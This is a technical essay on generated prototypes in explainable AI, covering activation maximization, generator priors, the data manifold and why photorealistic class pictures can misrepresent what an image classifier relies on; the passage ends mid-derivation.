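# Realism of generated prototypes in explainable AI: when synthetic pictures of a class mislead users

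## What a generated prototype is and what users are meant to learn from it

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of several classes. Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people what such programs base their decisions on. One of its tools is the prototype, which is an input (usually an image) that users see as representative of a class. A prototype can be a real photograph or a synthetic image, and the synthetic kind is called a *generated* prototype. For example, someone who wants to know what a classifier has learned under the label "lawn mower" can run a search that returns a synthetic picture of a lawn mower.

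For every image the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. Classifiers for ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs behind most experiments in this field, compute 1,000 of them. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp s_c(x)}{\sum_j \exp s_j(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes $j$. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of about 87%.

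Many explanation methods deal with one decision at a time. A heatmap, for instance, marks the pixels that contributed most to a photo's label. A prototype represents the whole class. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the task as mapping an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of. A network's output for "boat" is only a number, but a prototype shows the class as a picture, which anyone can look at. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) gives the example of computing a "typical" 5 from a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

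### Real examples, decoded vectors and synthesized inputs

The word "prototype" covers three things, each produced in a quite different way. The simplest is a real record from the data, such as a photograph, so its realism is not in question. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) describes prototype selection as a search for a subset of records similar to the one being classified. The practice continues in *Alike Parts* (2026), which selects prototypes using scores for how much each feature matters to the model.

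A prototype can also be a vector that a network has learned. Networks represent their inputs internally as vectors, and the space of these vectors is the latent space. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) examines ProtoPNet, a classifier that learns a few such vectors for each class and scores a new image by how close its patches come to them. The last step of training moves every learned vector onto the nearest patch of a training image, so the user ends up looking at a crop from a real photo. Other designs attach a decoder, a network that turns a vector back into an image, and then the picture need not match any real one. The same technique serves purposes other than explanation. *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment* (2026) clusters the latent vectors of a class, takes the cluster centres and renders them as images, all to build a small synthetic training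 set. (Networks with built-in prototypes have a further problem, since two patches can be close in latent space without looking alike.)

The most relevant prototypes here come from activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes a chosen output or internal unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to the classes of an ImageNet classifier. Researchers call it feature visualization when they use it to picture what a unit responds to. Much of the evidence on whether such pictures can be trusted comes from that wider use.

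*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) uses a narrower definition, under which an input counts as a prototype only if it both maximizes the class logit and keeps the network's internal activations close to those that natural images cause. The definition itself therefore addresses the main objection, and researchers can measure whether a given picture meets both conditions.

A prototype is easy to confuse with a counterfactual, which is made by changing one particular input. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) frames the counterfactual question as "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten 4 changed just enough for the classifier to output 9. A prototype of the class "9" has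 no starting image to stay close to. Montavon and colleagues point out that a penalty can be added for distance from a reference image, but as the penalty grows, the prototype converges to that image and stops being informative about the class.

### The two searches

In its basic form the search runs over inputs. Montavon and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{x} \; \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

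The variable $x$ is the image, treated as a list of pixel values, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $c$ for that image. The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values. It grows as the image moves away from the origin, which for the usual centred data is a uniform grey or the average image. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance counts against the class score.

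The program that solves this starts from a random or blank image, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the objective, shifts all pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculus to adjust the network's weights, which stay fixed here.

Some researchers maximize the logit $s_c(x)$ instead of the log-probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax shows what is at stake:

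$$\log p(c \mid x) = s_c(x) - \log \sum_j \exp s_j(x)$$

The probability of class $c$ can rise because the evidence for $c$ grows or because the evidence for other classes shrinks. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, lowering the second logit to 0 raises the first class from 87% to 96%, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximize the logit for this reason. But a picture made this way may not show what sets the class apart. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" tends to produce a picture that also strongly activates "impala", a similar-looking antelope. They recommend the log-probability instead. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that Tagade and Rumbelow dropped plain logit maximization when looking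 for trojans, which are planted responses to a trigger pattern, because the strong natural features of a class tended to crowd the planted one out of the picture.

The other search runs over codes. A generator is a network trained on data that turns a code, a vector of numbers, into a synthetic input. Write $z$ for the code and $g(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from it. The objective becomes

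$$\max_{z} \; \log p(c \mid g(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

and the prototype is the decoded solution, $x^* = g(z^*)$. The gradient now runs from the class output back through the classifier to the image, and from the image back through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The search can only return pictures that the generator is able to draw.

The penalty has a different meaning here than in pixel space. In many generators the codes follow a standard normal distribution, whose log-density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ plus a constant, so penalizing $\lVert z \rVert^2$ favors probable codes. Montavon and colleagues warn that a probable code does not guarantee a probable image, because the generator may map it to a region where real inputs are sparse.

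Three families of generator come up throughout this literature:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks in training against each other. The generator produces images from random codes, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer separate the two well.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses an image into a distribution over codes, with a decoder, which reconstructs the image from a code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls the codes toward a simple distribution. A code drawn fresh from that distribution then decodes into something resembling the data.
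- A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training adds noise to real images in varying amounts and teaches a network to remove it; generation starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. Many current systems run these steps in the latent space of a VAE, whose decoder makes the final picture.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) brought the search over codes into activation maximization. Its generator, trained partly in the GAN manner, reconstructs photographs from the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of a 2012 ImageNet classifier. The method searches for values of these numbers that produce images with a high score for a chosen output, using a logit instead of a log-probability. Current systems use the same scheme with different components. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt, passes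 it to Stable Diffusion, a frozen text-to-image diffusion model, and scores the resulting image with the classifier under study. For a class output, its loss is the negative logarithm of that output, which is the first term of the objective above with its sign reversed.

### Why synthesize a picture at all

Showing users the real photographs that score highest for a class is easier than generating a prototype, and the photographs are not fake. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues gave three reasons to generate images as well. First, the photographs may be unavailable, because the person examining a classifier often does not know what data it was trained on. Second, even a large dataset may lack informative images, since the space of possible images is vast. Third, a real photo does not show which of its features affect the score. If a photo of a lawn mower on grass scores high for "lawn mower",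 the grass may or may not have contributed. But if a search that starts from scratch adds grass to the image, they argued, one can be more confident that the network has learned to respond to grass.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential online article, likewise argues that optimization separates what causes a model's response from what merely occurs alongside those causes. It also acknowledges that real examples have the advantage of showing the variety within a class, whereas optimization usually produces one extreme case. When a class is spread out or falls into several clusters, no single prototype represents it.

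A generated prototype is meant to give the user a hypothesis about which features produce a label, and some ability to predict how the classifier will treat new images. The most valuable hypotheses concern features that should not affect the label. In *UNBOX* (2026), generated images for the class "baseball player" were dominated by surroundings typical of outdoor sports, more than by anything specific to baseball, and the classifier did confuse the class with soccer. In an older case from their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues also tested the hypothesis. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no bird. They then erased the bird from a real photo of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

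The picture only suggested a conclusion until that last test, on an edited photograph, confirmed it. Many users of an explanation will see only the picture, without the result of such a test.

The three reasons are also somewhat weaker when the search uses a generator. Training the generator still requires real images, though they need not be the classifier's own training data. The lawn mower argument is weakened more, because a generator trained on ImageNet has been trained on many pictures of mowers on lawns, so grass in the prototype could come from the generator rather than the classifier.

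### How a prototype can mislead

The main objection to generated prototypes can be set out as an argument.

1. The prototype is unlike any input the classifier meets in use.
2. What the classifier responds to in such an input differs from what it relies on for real inputs.
3. Users read the prototype as a picture of what it relies on for real inputs.

Therefore users come away with a wrong idea of the basis for the classifier's decisions.

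The first premise is hardly in dispute for unconstrained searches in pixel space. The 2019 survey shows the image that one such search produced for "bell pepper". It is fine-grained noise in which no person would recognize anything, but CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar high-frequency artifacts from unconstrained searches, so the problem persists in newer networks. With a penalty on pixel values, the results that Montavon and colleagues describe are mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns.

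But strangeness alone doesn't make a prototype misleading. A caricature looks like no real face, yet it can still show exactly the features by which people recognize a politician. *Fill in the blanks* (2024) lists "caricaturisation" among the names researchers have used for this kind of search. A strange picture misleads users only if the classifier responds to it on a different basis than it uses for photographs, and the main disagreement is over whether it does.

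Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved that a generated prototype can differ from what a unit responds to in natural photos. They wired a small circuit into an image classifier so that one unit responds to feathers in photos, while activation maximization on the same unit produces a donut. They present this deliberately modified classifier as a proof of concept, and also report measurements on ordinary networks that they interpret as signs of a milder mismatch. Tagade and Rumbelow answer that a better search yields prototypes that the network processes much as it processes photos. They accept that this offers no guarantee, but argue that test accuracy offers none either, because two models can agree on every test image and differ on the next one.

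Whether a generated prototype misleads users is a psychological question, and the answer depends on what they have been told. The noise image that CaffeNet labels a bell pepper accurately shows that this pattern produces that label. That is what someone worried about attacks on the system should look at, but the image misleads a doctor or regulator who takes it for a picture of how the system handles ordinary cases.

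Making prototypes look real, the obvious remedy, may also mislead users. A generator draws complete, natural-looking scenes whether or not the classifier uses every part of them. Users cannot tell which parts are there because they raise the classifier's score and which the generator added to complete the scene, so they may think the classifier uses features it ignores.

A toy case shows the mechanism. Suppose the code has two parts, $z = (u, v)$, where $u$ controls the mower and $v$ the surroundings, and suppose the classifier ignores the surroundings entirely. Then $p(c \mid g(u, v))$ depends on $u$ alone and the objective splits in two:

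$$\max_{u} \left[ \log p(c \mid g(u, \cdot)) - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2 \right] + \max_{v} \left[ -\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 \right]$$

The dot stands for $v$, the part of the code that doesn't affect the classifier's output. The best $v$ is zero, which the generator decodes into the surroundings at the centre of its code space. If most of the mowers in its training photos stood on lawns, those surroundings will probably be a lawn. The user sees the grass and concludes that it affects the classification, although the classifier never responded to it. By the same reasoning, optimizing in pixel space sets the ignored pixels to zero, which is grey. The grey picture looks worse but is less misleading, because it doesn't fill the ignored area with realistic surroundings.

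Researchers who work on these methods have acknowledged this problem. *Feature Visualization* notes that learned priors, which steer the search toward realistic inputs, give the most photorealistic pictures but can make it unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior. The 2019 survey raises the same risk, but notes that the 2016 generator could also produce unrealistic images when a network responded strongly to them. The risk has probably grown since, because a modern text-to-image model has its own strong visual associations with almost any label. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), for example, extracts the average image that a pre-trained diffusion model associates with a prompt, without using a classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same criticism of counterfactuals, arguing that an image made by a separate generator may look real but fail to reflect the classifier's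 actual decision boundaries.

How realistic a prototype should be depends partly on its purpose. Montavon and colleagues advise against a prior that fits the data too tightly when the goal is to find a model's faults, because such a prior could hide them. They consider a loose prior the greater danger when the goal is to learn about a class that the model already predicts correctly, because the search may end up far from any real data.

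### Realism, position on the data manifold, and faithfulness

Both worries trade on words that are easily run together. Realism is how much a prototype looks like real data to a person. The data manifold is the small region of all possible inputs in which real data lie, and whether a prototype belongs to it is a fact about the data, which a person's eye may get wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately a prototype shows what the classifier relies on for real inputs. (Plausibility, a fourth word, is best kept for how well the available checks support the claim that a prototype could be a real input. Some authors, Chowdhury and colleagues among them, use it for realism.)

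A picture can look real and still lie off the manifold, the region that natural photographs occupy. For example, a search can alter the pixels of a school bus photo so slightly that a person still sees an ordinary school bus, while the network labels it "ostrich". The usual view is that such altered images lie off the manifold. The picture would also be an unfaithful prototype of "ostrich".

A prototype can look unrealistic and still show accurately what a network has learned. In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on classes of altered photographs, some with the colour channels swapped, others blurred or cut into quarters and shuffled. The prototypes for those classes came out miscoloured, blurred or cut up. They look wrong to anyone who expects ordinary photographs, but they resemble the images the networks were trained on.

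Even an unedited photograph, which lies on the data manifold, can be an unfaithful prototype. A photograph of a bird on a branch, a seemingly ideal prototype for the captioning network's "bird", would lead users to suppose that the network needs the bird, even if the background alone is enough to produce that label.

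## Whether generated prototypes stay on the data manifold

The case against generated prototypes assumes that they are unlike any input the classifier receives in use. This is plainly true of the noise image that CaffeNet labels a bell pepper. A picture from a good generator is harder to judge because it looks like a photograph, so the assumption must be defined more precisely before anyone can test it.

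A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels is a list of 154,587 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions. Almost every point in that space is noise. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie, at least approximately, on a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Moving along this surface changes a picture the way real scenes change, for example when a lawn mower turns or the light fades, but a change that leaves the manifold adds specks and colour fringes that no scene produces.

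In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the "smallest set of probability 1" (*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2024), so a point is either in it or not. Density is the amount of probability per unit of volume around a point, and it varies by degree. If the data lay exactly on a thin surface, an ordinary density would be zero off the surface and infinite on it, so it would not be useful. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) therefore uses the density within the surface. Many practical models instead add a little noise to the data, which thickens the surface enough for an ordinary density to exist.

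### The most probable input is not a typical one

An obvious way to keep a prototype near the data is to make it as probable as possible. Montavon and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{x} \; \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is a density model of the data. By Bayes' rule the sum equals $\log p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant. The solution is therefore the most likely input for the class, as far as both models are accurate, and that sounds like exactly what a prototype should be. But in high dimensions the most likely point can be unlike anything in the data.

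Take a generator whose code consists of 512 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of the code is a sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so it comes out near 512, and the length near $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. The variance of the length is close to ½, as *Diamond in the rough* (2021) derives, so nearly all codes have lengths between about 20.5 and 24.7. The density, however, is highest at the origin, where the length is zero. If $q$ is the density and $z$ a code of typical length,

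$$\frac{q(0)}{q(z)} = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2\right) \approx e^{256} \approx 10^{111}$$

Random codes still almost never land near the origin, because there is so little volume there. A ball of half the typical radius has $2^{512}$ (about $10^{154}$) times less volume than the full ball, while the probability density inside it is at most $10^{111}$ times higher than at the typical radius. A random code therefore lands in the smaller ball less than once in $10^{42}$ draws.

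Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the standard definition of what random draws do look like. For a single high-dimensional input, the typical set contains every $x$ with

$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over random draws, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. An input can fail this condition by being either too improbable or too probable. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the inputs that meet it form a thin shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$. Their example is a Gaussian over images centred at uniform grey, where grey has the highest density of all images but samples never resemble it. This also explains why penalized pixel searches produce mostly grey prototypes. The penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ amounts to the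 log-density of such a Gaussian and pulls the search toward its centre, which is not a typical image even for that Gaussian.

Trained density models can also assign high density to images unlike their training data. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a model of clothing pictures that gives an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, though the model never generates one. Another model, trained on small photos of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to photos of house numbers than to its own training data.

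Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for diffusion models' most probable images. They altered the denoising process to favor regions of high density and compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level. None of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood. Depending on the noise level at which they switched to the altered process, the high-density images were blank, cartoon-like or blurry, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real face photo always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. Across 1,344 face images, some of them blurred, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of the compressed file.

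So a better density model alone does not fix the objective above, because the term $\log p(x)$ favors simple images and only the classifier's term can preserve detail.

A penalty on codes can have the same effect. *PULSE* (2020) sharpens small photos of faces by searching the inputs of StyleGAN, a GAN with 512-number codes and additional noise inputs for fine detail. A Gaussian prior drove those noise inputs toward zero, where StyleGAN's faces are smooth and lack detail. One remedy is to fix the code at its typical length and let only its direction vary. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that the right length isn't enough. A code with 22.6 as its first entry and zeros everywhere else has the right length, but random draws almost never contain an entry that large. *Mining the manifolds of deep generative models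 for multiple data-consistent solutions* (2022) also found the Gaussian assumption inaccurate for the inner codes that *PULSE* constrains, using StyleGAN models of knee scans, chest scans and faces.

### Averages fall between the data

Some methods use an average as the prototype or keep the search close to an average. In an experiment with handwritten digits, for instance, Montavon and colleagues penalized the distance between the code and the mean code of the class.

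Even in one dimension, the average of a dataset can fall where data are rare. Suppose half the data come from a Gaussian centred at −3 and half from one centred at +3, both with variance 1. The mean is 0, where each Gaussian has only $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1/90, of its peak height. Near either peak, almost all the density comes from one Gaussian, while at 0 both contribute equally, so the density at the mean is about 1/45 of the density at either peak. A class whose photos show either open or folded umbrellas has the same problem, because the average of the two kinds of photo shows neither an open umbrella nor a folded one.

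Averaging fails in high dimensions even when the data form a single cluster. Independent entries largely cancel out, so the mean of 100 random 512-number codes has a length of about 2.3, compared with about 22.6 for a single code. The mean therefore lies far inside the shell where the codes lie.

### Searching along the manifold

A search can be restricted to the data manifold instead of scoring inputs by density. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, show the difference this makes with two-dimensional data that lie on a parabola. A straight line separates the two classes, and a generator maps a single number, the code, to a point on the parabola. Starting from one data point, they search for an input that gets the other label. A search over the code moves along the parabola until it crosses the line. A search over all inputs leaves the parabola and can end far from it, at a point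 that has the new label but resembles no data.

As with counterfactuals, searching for a prototype along the data manifold gives a different result from searching the full input space. Suppose the data lie on the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, the generator is $g(z) = (z, z^2)$, and the class logit is $x_1 - x_2$. Along the parabola the logit is $z - z^2$, which peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0.5$, so the prototype is (0.5, 0.25). In the full plane the logit has no maximum. With the usual penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$, the search stops at (5, −5), where the logit is 10. No data point has a negative $x_2$ or a logit above 0.25.

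Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, work out what the generator does to each step of such a search. They study attacks that reconstruct faces from a face classifier, which use the same kind of search over codes. Let $J$ be the matrix that holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every entry of the code. A small step of size $\eta$ in the code then changes the image by about

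$$\Delta x \approx \eta \, J J^{\top} \nabla_x s_c(x)$$

The raw gradient $\nabla_x s_c(x)$ is the direction of pixel change that raises the logit fastest. Multiplying it by $J J^{\top}$ keeps only the part that runs along the generator's surface and rescales that part. At the origin, the parabola runs in the direction (1, 0), so the multiplication removes the downward component of the raw gradient (1, −1).

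For real networks, nearly all of each unrestricted step leads off the surface, which explains why pixel searches so easily end in noise. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length along a $k$-dimensional surface, which is 6% for a 512-number code and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Peng and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary face classifiers aligned with the surface only slightly better than random directions. This alignment stayed low during the search while the classifier's confidence rose steadily.

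Staying on the surface also helps expose biased training, as Joshi and colleagues showed with photos of celebrities. They trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond, one on all the faces and the other on a biased selection in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair a woman. They then used a generator to alter each face until the hair label flipped, and a separate classifier to check whether the apparent gender had changed too. It had changed for 17% of the faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second. For blond women, the share rose from 5% to 50%. But even with the first classifier, the apparent gender changed for 46% of the black-haired men. The generator could have caused some of those changes, because hair colour and gender also go together in its training photos.

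### How a generator's output leaves the manifold

The surface formed by the images a generator can produce is not the data manifold, so Joshi and colleagues call theirs a proxy. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) defines a generator's artifact in an image as the difference $x_G - x^*$, where $x_G$ is the generated image and $x^*$ is its projection onto the manifold of the real training data. A generator may also miss whole regions of the manifold. For example, the 2016 generator of Nguyen and colleagues drew the faces of people and animals badly.

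The search also introduces errors. A generator learns what to draw only for the codes that occur in training, but the search will double one entry of a code if that raises the logit, whether or not any training image had such a code. The 2016 generator is especially prone to this because its training included no rule for how codes should be distributed. It therefore has no natural way to sample random codes and no density that would show which codes are probable.

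Even with a perfect generator, keeping codes probable is not enough. Montavon and colleagues' caution that probable codes may decode to improbable inputs has an exact illustration in the two-peaked data above. Let a generator turn one standard normal code into one data value, and let it be an increasing function that reproduces the distribution exactly. By symmetry it maps the code 0 to the value 0. The most probable code thus decodes to the midpoint, where the data have 1/45 of their peak density. The density of an output is the density of its code divided by how much the generator stretches the surrounding codes:

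$$p(g(z)) = \frac{q(z)}{g'(z)}$$

At $z = 0$ the generator stretches distances between codes 90-fold, because it has to map a continuous range of codes across the gap between the peaks. A penalty on $z^2$ pushes the search toward $z = 0$, and so into that gap. Image generators have the same problem wherever a continuous code space has to connect kinds of picture with no real examples in between.

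### Keeping codes within range

Nguyen and colleagues used a hand-designed penalty and limits to keep codes from drifting to abnormal values. The codes are activations of fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet. The search subtracts a small penalty on the length of the code, weighted by $\lambda = 0.005$. To find the normal range of values, the researchers ran validation photographs through the network and recorded how strongly each of fc6's 4,096 units responded. They then clipped every entry of the code to between 0 and three standard deviations. The lower limit is 0 because these units cannot have negative activations. They called the clipping a primitive prior and reported that it improved the images substantially.

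They also tried generators for the codes of other layers. Codes from convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a small patch of the image, produced repeated fragments of objects. The scenes were coherent when the codes came from fully connected layers, probably because each unit there draws on the whole image. For the remaining settings, such as the step size, they ran a random search and kept whatever produced the best-looking pictures. They had no automatic criterion because they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated the unit and how recognizable it was. Similarly, Montavon and colleagues found that a digit classifier assigned full confidence to every prototype, but only those made with a density model or a decoder looked sharp and realistic.

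Clipping limits each entry of the code separately, so it can allow combinations that never occur in real photographs. Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to rigging, and no photograph activates both strongly. Clipping would still allow a code in which both values are high but within their permitted ranges. Ruling out such combinations requires a model of how the entries vary together.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to learn such a model. They use a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore codes after someone has added noise to them. Call its output $R(z)$. If $z$ is an unusual code, $R(z)$ lies in the direction of more usual ones. For small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the relation is approximately

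$$\frac{R(z) - z}{\sigma^2} \approx \nabla_z \log p(z)$$

The search can therefore climb toward probable codes without ever computing a density. Each step combines three movements:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \varepsilon_1 \left( R(z_t) - z_t \right) + \varepsilon_2 \nabla_z \log p(c \mid g(z_t)) + \text{noise}$$

The $\varepsilon_1$ term pulls the code toward the codes of generic images, and the $\varepsilon_2$ term pulls it toward the class. The noise, whose size is set by $\varepsilon_3$, keeps the search from settling on a single picture. The 2016 penalty corresponds to $R(z) = 0$ with no noise, so it pulls every code toward zero, regardless of where the codes of real images lie.

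The first learned prior, a seven-layer autoencoder for the codes, gave pictures much like those of the earlier method, and the researchers suspected that it modelled the codes poorly. A Version that reconstructed the code through an image worked better. The generator draws a picture from the code, the classifier's early layers turn the picture back into a code, and the result serves as $R(z)$. Codes that this process changes are pulled toward codes that it preserves. The best variant used $\varepsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon_2 = 1$ and noise of only $10^{-17}$. Larger values of $\varepsilon_1$ made the pictures generic and less specific to the class.

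The newer method mostly improved variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the 2016 method kept producing a close-up of the flower against green, much like the nine training photos that score highest for the class. The newer method produced more varied views, closer to the range in randomly chosen cardoon photos. With noise of the right size, it would sample from the distribution of inputs for the class instead of searching for the most probable one, so its images would be typical by construction. However, the best-looking variant uses almost no noise, which makes it closer to a search than to proper sampling.

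The evidence for realism in that work is largely visual, and the prior sometimes failed. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some pictures scored high for the caption although a person could not recognize anything in them. The researchers noticed that the generator tends to turn unrealistic codes back into realistic-looking images. This helps produce good pictures, but it also means that a convincing picture does not prove that the search stayed among codes that real photographs produce.

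### Photorealistic pictures that networks can tell from photographs

Image generators have improved greatly since 2016, and people can easily mistake the best ones' pictures for photographs. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (October 2026), Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk tested whether such pictures also lie on the data manifold of real photographs. They were studying the training of classifiers on synthetic data, but their result is directly relevant to prototypes.

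The study used eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, with 1,300 photographs each. A vision-language model wrote a caption for every photo, and four generators used the captions as prompts: FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three recreated all 10,400 photos. HunyuanImage takes a lot of compute to run, so it made only 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200. Because every synthetic picture is based on the caption of a real photo, the real and synthetic sets should differ little in subject matter.

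A network based on V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet, then learned to tell real pictures from synthetic ones. Odunlami and colleagues report "almost perfect accuracy" for all four generators. If some rule could separate the two kinds of picture without any error, their distributions would not overlap. The network made a few errors, and the researchers treat its accuracy as evidence, but not proof, that the distributions mostly do not overlap.

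A second experiment shows why the separation could matter. They trained a classifier on synthetic pictures with correct labels and on real pictures with the labels reversed. It ended up with at most 0.5% errors on synthetic pictures and 99.25% on real ones. Anyone who examined this classifier only through generated pictures would find nothing wrong with it. Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, and the researchers say so. When they trained 90 networks of varied design on synthetic pictures alone, those with fewer errors on synthetic test pictures generally had fewer on real ones as well, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. (This is a correlation across networks. It doesn't show that any one network handles a synthetic bear and a real bear in the same way.)

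Separate supports can still be very close together. For example, one set of points could lie along a line and another along a parallel line a thousandth of a unit above it. The sets share no point, and a simple rule separates them perfectly, yet each point is very close to one in the other set. A network might tell synthetic bears from real ones by their anatomy or by a faint regularity in the texture, and its accuracy alone does not show which. The study also used ordinary prompted pictures. A prototype search adds guidance from the classifier, which gives no reason to expect its results to lie closer to real photographs.

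The premise that prototypes fall outside the real data, if read strictly, probably holds even for photorealistic ones. But it then includes differences too small for any person to notice, and a classifier may or may not respond to them.

### Whether a prototype has to be a likely input

Defenders of generated prototypes can reply that a prototype was never meant to be a likely input. A plate in an anatomy atlas shows no actual patient, but students learn more from it than from a random photograph of an operation. Typicality may even be the wrong goal. A typical photo of a lawn mower includes a lot of detail unrelated to mowers, such as a particular shadow or fence. Leaving out this detail makes a picture atypical but may make it clearer. On this view, the cartoons of Karczewski and colleagues are a reasonable style for a prototype, and anyone who wants a likely input can look at a photograph.

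This reply is sound when the classifier applies the same rule to the idealized input as to real ones. It does so in the parabola example, because the logit is linear and its weights are the same everywhere. The prototype (5, −5) lies far from all data, but it correctly shows that the classifier rewards a large first number and a small second one. The prototype on the parabola, (0.5, 0.25), is a possible input but is less informative, because it doesn't show this preference when the first number determines the second on the curve.

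Deep networks offer no such guarantee. Training fits a network's behaviour to the data, and away from the data the network can follow a different rule, just as the classifier with reversed labels followed different rules for two sets of pictures with matching content. Montavon and colleagues think a prior that merely favours natural colours can be enough for finding faults, but someone who wants to know how the classifier recognizes ordinary mowers needs more. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows how to put it back and roughly how much the answer will change. The user of a prototype can do the equivalent only if someone has tested the suggested feature on real photographs, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they erased the bird from its branch.

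## How much of the picture comes from the generator and how much from the classifier

Anyone who wants to test a prototype's features on real photographs first has to know which features are there because of the classifier. The search maximizes the sum of a term from the classifier and a term from the prior, and it doesn't record which features are due to each term.

Montavon and colleagues maximize $\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is highest where $p(x \mid c)$ is highest. But a trained classifier only estimates $p(c \mid x)$, so the search finds the most likely input for the class as that classifier defines it. If a classifier labels every watermarked photo a horse, watermarks are part of its definition of a horse, and whether one appears in the prototype depends on how much density the prior gives to watermarked photos.

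Montavon and colleagues sketch four cases, ranging from no prior to one that overfits its data. Without a prior, the search maximizes only the class probability, and with an overfitted one it maximizes practically only the prior. The prior can easily outweigh the classifier when the search maximizes the sum of the log class probability and the log prior. Raising the class probability from 1% to 100% adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to that sum, while moving a 512-number code from a typical position to the centre of its distribution adds about 256. The classifier therefore barely affects the result unless the search gives the prior a small weight or uses the logit, which has no upper limit.

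An overfitted prior puts almost all its density on pictures very close to its training data. If none of those had watermarks, the search won't return a picture with one, however strongly the classifier responds to watermarks. The user then sees a realistic horse even though the classifier can identify the class without one, which is why Montavon and colleagues warn against such priors for validating a model. With a weak prior, the search can go wherever the class probability is highest, possibly far from any data. The picture can then be unrepresentative of the class even if the classifier labels every real photo correctly.

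### One classifier, two opposite pictures

An example with two features shows how far the prior can change the answer. Let $x_1$ be how strongly the object appears and $x_2$ how strongly a spurious mark appears, such as a watermark. The logit is $x_1 + 3x_2$, so the mark counts three times as much as the object, and the only other class has a fixed logit of 0. The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero in which the two features vary independently, $x_1$ with variance 1 and $x_2$ with variance $v$. The search maximizes

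$$-\log\left(1 + e^{-(x_1 + 3x_2)}\right) - \frac{x_1^2}{2} - \frac{x_2^2}{2v}$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$x_1 = 1 - p, \qquad x_2 = 3v\,(1 - p)$$

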